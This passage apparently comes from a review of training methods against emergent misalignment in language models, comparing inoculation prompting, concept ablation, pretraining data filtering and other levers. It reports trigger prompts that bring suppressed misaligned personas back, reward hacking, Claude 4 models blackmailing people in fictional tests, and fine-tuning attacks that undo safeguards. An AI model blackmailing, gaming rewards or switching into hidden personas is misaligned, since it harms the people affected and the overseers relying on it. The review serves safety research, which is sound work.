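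The suppressed behaviour is also easy to bring back. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, misalignment returned with the prompt "You are evil" and, more surprisingly, with "You write secure code". Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against adopting Hitler's persona. In most runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, it claimed to be Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% for models trained without inoculation. Even the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could trigger the persona.

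The leftover behaviour is weaker when a model trains on its own answers. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave 21.6% misaligned answers when the inoculation prompt was restored if it had trained on another model's answers, and 11.6% if it had trained on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also lowered the rate, from 6.3% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Inoculation may therefore leave less of this behaviour behind when reinforcement learning trains a model on its own current answers and reasoning than in supervised fine-tuning.

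### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks an unwanted concept inside the model while it trains. If v is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the training program replaces the activations h with

h − (h·v)v

This removes the part of h that lies along v, so training can't lower the loss by using the concept. In the two-weight model, blocking the broad habit turns the input (2,1) into (0,1), and training from zero ends at (0,5). Adding the extra safe example gives the same solution, but this method needs no added training data.

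According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models of 24 and 32 billion parameters, and gave a better trade-off with task performance than early stopping. But each model needed its own sparse autoencoder (a second network that splits the model's activations into more interpretable features), and people had to decide which features were harmful. Nobody has shown that the method works across as many model families and sizes as early stopping.

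It may also work less well on other problems. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested it on a different side effect, activation biases that reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. Removing five directions during training reduced these biases modestly, but they remained substantial in every model.

Concept ablation is a borderline lever. It keeps the stated objective but computes the loss on activations altered according to a person's judgement about what is harmful.

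### Filtering the pretraining data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons by filtering the data. A program searched every document for suspicious terms. A small classifier could then examine the documents with at least two such terms and keep the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the training computation and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

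The strength of filtering is that later training doesn't easily undo it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the filtered knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 steps, while attackers have typically undone defences added after pretraining within a few hundred. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, quickly lost its effect even when the model was fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

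In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not many, and each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing time. The dataset they used was part of a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and it was designed to contain only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

Filtering training data seems to be effective at removing knowledge but not at preventing harmful behaviour. A model can't easily reconstruct missing laboratory facts, but complying with a harmful request requires no specialised knowledge. Consistent with this, Maini and colleagues' models became slightly less safe when trained on only harmless text. Filtering did not prevent emergent misalignment either. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned models on three kinds of bad advice, starting from four pretraining conditions that included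 one with filtered data, and every model became misaligned.

### The methods side by side

The figures below come from experiments with different models and tests, so they give only a rough idea of relative strength. Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge model or threshold.

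| Method | Main effect | Cost | Access needed | After further training | Must someone recognise the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Kept 90% of the skill in 5 of 7 misaligned code runs, but in no model trained on medical advice | Tests at many checkpoints | Checkpoints, or the learning rate | Unknown | Yes, in the model's answers |
| Safety text placed last | Refusal fell 15 points less | Only reordering | Pretraining data | Partly survived DPO | Only to write the text |
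| KL penalty | Misalignment down about 90% | About half of the task learning | The loss | Misalignment returned quickly | No, but the starting model must be safe |
| Selected safe examples | Misalignment down 85–95% | About 5% more data | Fine-tuning data | Unknown | Yes, to build misaligned models for scoring |
| Inoculation prompting | Misalignment down 39–85% | Almost none | Training prompts | Unknown, and prompts bring it back | Yes, well enough to describe it |
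| Concept ablation | Misalignment down about 90% | A sparse autoencoder and human review | Weights and activations | Unknown | Yes, inside the model |
| Pretraining filter | Resisted 10,000 steps of relearning | Under 1% more computation | All pretraining data | Survived | Yes, in the text |

The entry on further training with the KL penalty comes from Soligo's team. According to Kaczér and colleagues, the team found that misalignment spread after only a little fine-tuning without the penalty.

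The last column is the best argument for some of the levers. A low learning rate, like the KL penalty, can protect a model even if the developer doesn't know what the fine-tuning might damage. Every method that is good at separating the skill from the harm needs some description of the harm, whether as labels, a prompt, a direction in the activations or a misaligned model. Early stopping needs a test that detects the harm, but it still can't separate the harm from a skill that the model learns at the same time.

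### Which combinations have researchers tested?

Most of the levers don't change the training examples, so a developer could use them and also change the data. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest applying concept ablation and then stopping early, but leave testing this to future work. Kaczér and colleagues used a single learning rate and one pass through the data in their main experiments, so they can't say whether a lower rate would reduce the number of safe examples needed.

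Anthropic found that training for more passes through the data sometimes weakened inoculation. If that holds generally, early stopping would both limit the misalignment itself and preserve the effect of the inoculation prompt.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation earlier, into midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, and marked the unwanted behaviour with an invented token. The behaviour still returned when a prompt contained the token, and often when a prompt negated it or used an English synonym. How strongly it returned varied widely between seeds. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a repair for ordinary inoculation. After inoculated fine-tuning, a second stage restores the inoculation prompt and trains the model to answer as it would without the prompt.

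O'Brien and colleagues combined data filtering with circuit breaking. The combination largely stopped the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and it resisted several other attacks better than filtering alone. It failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and put the information in the prompt.

### What developers say they do

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its safety training after Claude 4 models blackmailed people in fictional tests. They trace the problem to gaps in the safety data, which was mostly chats in which the model had no tools. They report three kinds of change, which they say Anthropic has applied to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

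The first involves both content and placement. Before post-training, the model trains on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. In experiments this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the gains persisted through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained with and without the documents, but did not test the same documents at another stage. The result is therefore evidence that the content helps, but it doesn't show whether the placement matters.

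Better fine-tuning examples also made a large difference. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which the model advises users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked as well and improved behaviour more in less similar situations.

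For the third change, Anthropic added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to its reinforcement learning environments for safety, even though the tasks did not require the tools. Misalignment then fell faster during training. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of these changes would stop a model from learning to exploit badly designed rewards.

Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Anthropic researchers reported that inoculation reduced the misalignment resulting from reward hacking by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that the company had started using it to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently confirmed a benefit in an open reinforcement learning environment, with four or five runs per condition. Training in environments without the weakness that allowed reward hacking also reduced misalignment. Synthetic documents intended to have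 the same effect as the inoculation prompt did not reduce it, although tests suggested that the model had absorbed their message.

Several developers, including Anthropic in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, also say they filter harmful material out of their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues note that none of them gives precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

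Direct statements about the levers themselves are rarer, though DeepSeek-AI did explain why it limited preference rewards in R1's training. Anthropic assesses alignment during training and watches large runs for unexpected behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues describe this monitoring but not how Anthropic decides which checkpoint to release, so it is a natural inference, but only an inference, that the results inform that decision. Similarly, a developer's use of Muon or a mixture-of-experts architecture is no evidence that it chose them for safety, because both have obvious advantages in speed and cost.
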